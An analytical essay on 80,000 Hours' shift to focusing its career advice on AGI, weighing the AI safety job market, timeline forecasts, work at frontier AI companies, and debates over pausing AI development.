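Another commenter in that thread asked how the charity had approached the mental health effects of telling young people about existential risks, and whether it could recommend other routes for people whose temperament doesn't suit the work. The commenter expected to be decent at AI safety but had decided against it, partly because it "would totally fry my nerves". The charity replied that it had nothing official on this, although it had covered other mental health topics. It said the issue was one reason staff did not think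 everyone should work on AI, and that they had written a little about what to do when an argument is convincing but not motivating.

This is sensible advice about choosing a job, but it barely addresses people who become frightened just from reading or watching. The charity now reaches far more of them through its videos.

80,000 Hours aims much of its work at people young enough for these worries to apply. In its May 2026 strategy, it described its audience as students and professionals typically aged 18 to 45, with the website aimed mostly at the younger end. Staff think younger people are more willing to change careers and do unusual things, but they say older people can often contribute sooner, which matters more the sooner AGI arrives. The advice, headhunting and video teams try to reach the whole range.

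Offering career advice to people who are still choosing careers is not sinister. But someone who changes direction at 20 has less experience and fewer savings to fall back on than someone who does so at 40, so it matters a good deal whether there are jobs in the field they move into.

### Are there jobs?

Employers hire through 80,000 Hours. In the employer survey that counted 181 placements, 45 organisations gave usable answers about applicant quality, and 80,000 Hours calculated that its job board supplied about a fifth of their top candidates. The board lists jobs outside AI too, so these figures don't show how many people found work in AI safety. They also don't show how many applied and failed.

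Researchers usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, a training programme of a few months with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the evidence, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish such programmes that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Those who get in seem to do well. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though alumni of less prestigious programmes may do worse.

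At a 3% acceptance rate, most applications fail, though more than 3% of applicants may eventually get in because many apply to several programmes. Some rejections are bad luck, since selectors have little time for each application and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict performance only moderately well.

Beginners also face a shortage of supervisors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations with money to hire often couldn't take on more juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few. These organisations therefore looked for people who could work almost independently from the start.

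AI is making this worse. Experienced engineers can spot and correct bad AI-written code, which juniors often accept. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, about when a student who chooses AI safety today would start looking for a job. This is bad news for a website aimed at young people, though the evidence is impressions from a small number of interviews, mostly about technical work.

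Experience doesn't guarantee a job either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Some posts stayed empty for months because employers preferred a vacancy to a bad hire. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated people may be overrepresented in the sample.

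In February 2026, Nick (2026) asked on the Forum, in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, how all this fitted with the charity's message. Nick pointed out that technology companies short of staff during the pandemic had hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, and argued that AI safety organisations would do the same if they were as desperate as they sounded. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge a role needs, and that organisations find it very hard to manage more people. He added that competition is especially fierce for jobs at EA organisations, and that many useful jobs are elsewhere.

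Both explanations fit the interviews, but they support the claim that the field needs more people who can lead, supervise or work alone, not the broader claim that "we need more people". Nick Laing, who had criticised the original announcement, asked whether the field needed more jobs before it needed more applicants, and whether organisations like 80,000 Hours were being honest enough about the job market.

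The charity does have a reason to recruit widely. It thinks a few people do far more good than the rest, and nobody can reliably identify them at 20, so it may have to encourage many students in order to find them. That could be the best policy for the world even if most of those students never get a job in the field. But the students bear the risk, and they can only accept it knowingly if someone tells them the odds.

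Ula Zarosa, another commenter, doubted that anyone could explain the odds without putting off the people employers need. Ebenezer Dukakis thought the greater risk was to the movement's reputation, and compared it to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. He wrote that the restaurant could keep advertising but should mention that it only has enough tacos for the first 50.

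## Why do people who expect AGI soon defend the shift, and what do some of them reject?

Many defenders of the shift reasoned that if AGI may be five years away, acting in time justifies accepting a smaller audience and a crowded job market. Several of them worked for 80,000 Hours or in AI safety. But some of the harshest critics also expected AGI soon. They thought the charity had seen the danger and chosen the wrong response.

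### Reasons to move

In the 80,000 Hours thread, Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the charity from CEA and had no part in the decision, argued that organisations should act on what their staff believe. In Messinger's view, a charity whose job includes telling people important things would let them down if they missed "the biggest thing currently happening". Messinger wanted people to properly consider rules of thumb and outside opinion before acting, and acknowledged that staff might be wrong about the size of AI risk or of other problems. They might also damage EA's intellectual life in the long run, which Messinger called "eating the seed corn".

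Conor Barnes defended the July 2026 cut to the job board with the same argument. In the 80,000 Hours post, Barnes wrote that staff could have kept listing senior roles in global health and animal welfare out of habit, to hold on to part of the audience, or from a sense of obligation to EA, but would rather act on their beliefs.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants the charity to keep a broad focus that its staff no longer believe in. It can't show that the staff are right, or settle how heavily to commit to a best guess, and zdgroff, who had the same best guess, would have committed less to it.

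A second defence appealed to cause neutrality. One commenter in the 80,000 Hours thread praised the charity for following new information to the most cost-effective cause. Another pointed out that it had always left out causes it thought less important, such as opera, beach clean-ups and college scholarships. But 80,000 Hours had already ranked AI first for nine years. The main change by 2025 was the expected date of AGI. Under cause neutrality, that called for a new plan only if an earlier date made work on AI more valuable relative to everything else. Staff thought it did, because people could still influence the rules for AGI.

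Other people wanted EA to move faster. One commenter had been "very concerned" that the larger EA organisations would react too slowly as AI risk became more urgent, and was relieved to see one of them act. 80,000 Hours said that even before the announcement, people in EA had pressed it on whether its plans matched its own beliefs about timelines. But moving quickly is less valuable if the change is hard to undo, and Rocky had argued that nobody could easily rebuild the old service. Messinger had worried in the past about parts of EA jumping too quickly at whatever was "shiny and new", but thought 80,000 Hours had discussed this change for long enough.

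### The evidence on timelines

The announcement cited four pieces of evidence that AGI might come by 2030: a forecast from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions; the research group Epoch's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI systems; the views of people at AI companies; and Convergence Analysis's review of the arguments. Commenters mostly criticized the Metaculus forecast.

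One of them "strongly" objected that the Metaculus question is about AGI in name only. To resolve it, an AI has to pass a couple of benchmarks in coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car, and pass for a human in conversation. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, or tests whether the AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person. An AI might therefore meet the criteria and still be unable to replace an ordinary office worker.

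Niel Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy". Bowerman had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved in a few years, and said staff primarily used Google DeepMind's definition of AGI internally. Bowerman also thought AI might become strategically important before it met that definition, for instance by automating AI research. The objector found this reassuring. When someone asked for a better forecast to show newcomers, the only suggestion was a report by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who was about to join 80,000 Hours, and the person who suggested it hadn't read it.

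The other dispute was about the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Based on the results, the commenter who feared for animals under human-controlled AI thought a sudden transformation was unlikely in the short or medium term, but admitted that the tournament's questions had not covered exactly that.

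Cody Fenwick replied that a lot had happened since 2022. The Metaculus forecast for AGI was around 2056–2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later. Fenwick added that more than 1,500 people had forecast on Metaculus, against about 30 superforecasters in the tournament.

The first point is much better than the second, because a large crowd can share the same mistake and superforecasters have at least earned some trust. Fenwick was also relying on the question that Bowerman had just called mediocre. Answers to that question can still show a change of direction, since it was an equally poor measure of AGI in 2022, but part of the change may only mean that AI got better at benchmarks faster than people expected. A forecast that moved by more than 25 years in three years could also presumably move again.

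Some close observers of AI now take much earlier dates seriously. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI capable of all remote work, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, though they also might not.

That warning includes no probability. Even so, many readers thought "AGI by 2030 is plausible" was a bold claim in March 2025, and it now sounds cautious.

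The charity's own published dates are later. In its edited announcement, 80,000 Hours considers 2030–2035 more likely than the years before 2030. In its May 2026 strategy it wrote "likely by 2040", but explained in a footnote that it had chosen a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated, and asked readers not to treat it as the charity's current view. Barnes wrote in July that transformative AI was "quite plausible" within five years.

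### What an earlier date doesn't settle

If AGI is coming sooner, work on it is more urgent, but it doesn't follow that a given person can do much. Barnes accepted that work in global health, animal welfare and climate "remains much more tractable", meaning that an extra person makes more headway there, and judged that the importance and urgency of AI outweighed this. That may be right, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive can't establish it, because someone could accept every date above and still think that most individual careers will barely change the outcome.

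Very short timelines also weaken the case for some of a careers charity's work. MacAskill worries that students may need three years to become useful, and the same concern applies to anyone who has to retrain. If AI overtakes the best researchers within a year, most people who start preparing now will be too late to influence how that happens, although there may be plenty for them to do afterwards. The case for moving people into new careers is probably strongest if AGI is five to ten years away, which is close to what the charity now says it expects.

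Barnes kept junior roles in other areas on the job board, partly as training for later work on AI. This is in tension with expecting AGI soon, because the training helps only if people have time to move into AI work before AGI arrives.

Timelines also don't determine which organisation should give career advice, since people who want to work on other problems still need it. Barnes acknowledged that reasonable people could consider the excluded roles just as valuable, wrote that "we could be wrong", and linked more prominently to three other job boards. Staff had been working with those boards so that the boards could support employers 80,000 Hours used to help.

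### If progress stalls

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI progress levelled off. Arden Koehler answered that this would embarrass the charity but probably be good for the world. Koehler also promised to tell readers that AGI might take longer than staff feared, so that anyone choosing a path that works out only if AGI comes soon would know they were making a bet. Messinger expected that many people would have to "eat non-zero crow" after a real plateau, but didn't want to hide the charity's beliefs to protect its reputation.

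Another commenter wondered why people discussed only the downside. They argued that 80,000 Hours and EA would surely gain credibility if 80,000 Hours turned out to have identified "the biggest cause ever" early.

80,000 Hours might get credit if AGI arrives soon, but credit would be harder to get than blame. If AGI arrives in 2030 and nothing terrible happens, the charity will have been right about the date, but its critics will say that it exaggerated the danger. Its staff may believe that safety work prevented a disaster, but they will struggle to prove it, much as engineers struggled to prove that their work had prevented trouble from the millennium bug. If a disaster does happen, being right will be little comfort. The charity benefits most clearly in the period before anyone knows the outcome, which may be now, when officials and journalists look for people who took AI seriously before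 it was fashionable.

Barnes now considers a plateau "very unlikely", and nothing in late 2026 looks like one, so Harnes's scenario is a smaller worry for now than it was in March 2025.

### Conditions for turning back

One Forum user suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to conditions for returning to its old focus. For example, it could promise to leave "emergency AGI response mode" if yearly investment in AI fell below a certain sum, or if models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030. The user left the figures blank for the charity to fill in. Such a commitment would reassure people in other causes that AI safety wasn't permanently taking over EA.

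80,000 Hours does not appear to have specified what would end its focus on AGI. Staff said in the announcement that they would identify warning signs and revisit their priorities after 2025. The summary of the 2025 review that the charity posted on the Forum reports the new focus but not what would end it. The May 2026 strategy promises only in general terms to change course if AI stops being the most pressing problem. Barnes's July post comes closest to a condition. It says that jobs in other areas would become relatively more important if AI plateaued, but it doesn't define a plateau.

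It would already have been useful for 80,000 Hours to publish the conditions under which it would reconsider its strategy. When staff pushed back their expected date for AGI, readers could not tell whether this was a small correction or a step towards reconsidering.

The proposed conditions are flawed too, because they test only whether AI is still advancing. Investment can fall in a financial panic while the technology improves, and a benchmark that looks demanding one year may be easy the next. More importantly, AI could meet every target while the charity's strategy fails for another reason, such as a shortage of jobs for the people it recruits. In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours mentioned new information about "our ability to have an impact" as a possible reason to think again. With AI advancing this fast, a condition about the charity's impact is more likely to matter. It could,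 for example, specify how many people the charity expects to move into useful AI work who would not have got there anyway, and by when.

### Can AGI go well?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, was glad that 80,000 Hours was giving AI risk more attention but called its stated aim "catastrophically naive". He argued that people who talk of helping the transition to AGI go well are assuming that researchers can solve alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people want), that countries can agree on and enforce safety treaties in time, and that today's children can then flourish in a world with AGI. He had seen no principled argument for any of these assumptions. He thought there might be no safe way to build AGI for centuries, in which case the charity should say so and campaign to shut down AGI development. He believed that anything less would give false comfort to developers,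 politicians and the public.

Greg Colbourn asked whether a good transition to AGI was even possible. He wanted a large share of resources to go to slowing or stopping AGI, for instance through a global non-proliferation treaty.

Bowerman agreed that more time would be very useful, but doubted that anyone could achieve a really effective pause. Bowerman also guessed that AGI was less likely to end in disaster than Colbourn believed, but didn't have time to go through the arguments. Colbourn replied that getting through the transition safely looked much harder than getting a pause. Colbourn estimated that most people in EA put the chance of catastrophe at 1–20%, and said they assume things turn out fine by default without properly justifying it. In Colbourn's view, they expect alignment to work well enough to keep humans alive, but don't think through what happens when slightly misaligned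 systems run more and more of the world.

Koehler replied to Miller that a pause, even a long one, would probably be good if everyone observed it, and that working out how to get one fell within the new strategy. Koehler added that a crisis like Covid might suddenly make a pause politically possible. But Koehler considered alignment reasonably likely to succeed, though "very far from guaranteed", and didn't think survival depended on the treaties Miller described. Koehler thought that stopping the whole world from developing such a commercially exciting technology was less likely to work than alignment, so trying to do it would be a bad strategy.

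Each side asked the other to show that its preferred route was possible, and neither really did. Miller is right that confidence in alignment needs an argument, but the lack of a good one doesn't prove that alignment is impossible. Colbourn's challenge is harder to answer, because someone choosing a career needs to know how much their own work would improve the odds of each route. Even if a pause is unlikely, it might be the better thing to work on if few people are trying. Bowerman and Koehler gave their impressions of which route was more likely to succeed, but neither estimated how much an extra person could add.

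### Working for the companies

Miller also accused 80,000 Hours of doing "a lot of harm" by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies and improve them from within. The companies had hired these recruits, talked about risk and kept racing, and he thought the recruits mainly helped the companies look responsible.

Raemon (2024) had made this argument earlier in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, calling OpenAI manipulative and reckless and asking 80,000 Hours to stop advertising its jobs. Raemon thought Anthropic should be dropped too, but found that case less clear. Barnes had also lost confidence in OpenAI by then, and had restricted OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer.

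80,000 Hours' main advice on these jobs is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), whose recommendation is "it's complicated". Koehler (2024) posted a revised version on the Forum, explaining that events over the previous year had made staff more concerned about such jobs. The revised article concedes much to Miller. It says that the "overwhelming majority" of roles at these companies probably speed up the development of dangerous systems, and that readers should generally avoid work that has this as a main effect. It adds that social pressure at the company may change employees' minds and that high pay makes it harder to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

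80,000 Hours argues that some safety, security and policy roles at AI companies are among the most valuable jobs anywhere. People there can study their company's strongest models, with more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would have elsewhere.

In another Forum thread, Miller asked why the board still listed dozens of jobs at these companies. Barnes replied that the board's policy was to exclude roles that advance AI capabilities, and invited people to report any that were about safety in name only. One commenter defended the listings, arguing that somebody would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better if those people cared about safety. 80,000 Hours itself doesn't put much weight on that argument. It points out in its article that a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so a good recruit makes things worse if the work is harmful.

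Another commenter compared listing the jobs to recruiting prison guards while believing that prisons are deplorable. The commenter argued that if the real reason for taking a job is to do less harm than the next applicant would, the advertisement should say so. Barnes answered that the board would never list a role for that reason, because it would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

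Barnes's policy is coherent if safety work at these companies reduces the danger. Miller denies that it can, because he thinks nobody will be able to align superintelligent AI, so he would object however carefully the roles were chosen. His claim about past harm needs different evidence. Safety-minded staff failed to stop the companies from racing, but that doesn't show whether the companies would have been slower or more careful without them.

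The charity has since begun speaking to AI company employees more directly. In *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page that accompanies a video about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples of people from OpenAI who used theirs. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won some commitments. Jade Leung left and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Leung's and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI presumably helped them to be taken seriously after they left.

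The article on whether to take such a job warns that it may go out of date quickly, but it has had no substantial update since August 2024.

### Slowing down

80,000 Hours has changed its position more on slowing AI than on working for AI companies. By September 2026, the site menu above its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed "AI safety advocacy" as a career path, alongside technical research and policy.

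In November, Wiblin argued in the charity's newsletter that the US government would have "little difficulty" stopping a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people know how to pursue it. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. If China also came to see the race as unacceptably dangerous, the two countries could agree to "pace" development. If China didn't, he thought the US could share evidence of the risks, offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects.

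That is very different from Koehler's view in 2025 that trying to get the world to stop would be a bad strategy. The two views are not strictly contradictory, since Wiblin was describing what governments could do if voters cared enough, and he thought voters did not yet care enough. But he also thought ordinary people could change this, and he asked readers to start that week by talking to friends, posting on social media and contacting their representatives.

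Colbourn could fairly cite that part of the argument as support, but Miller could not, because Wiblin still wants countries to develop superintelligence, carefully and more slowly. Wiblin was also giving a personal view of the most useful projects for people who can't change jobs, and 80,000 Hours has not made halting AGI its goal.
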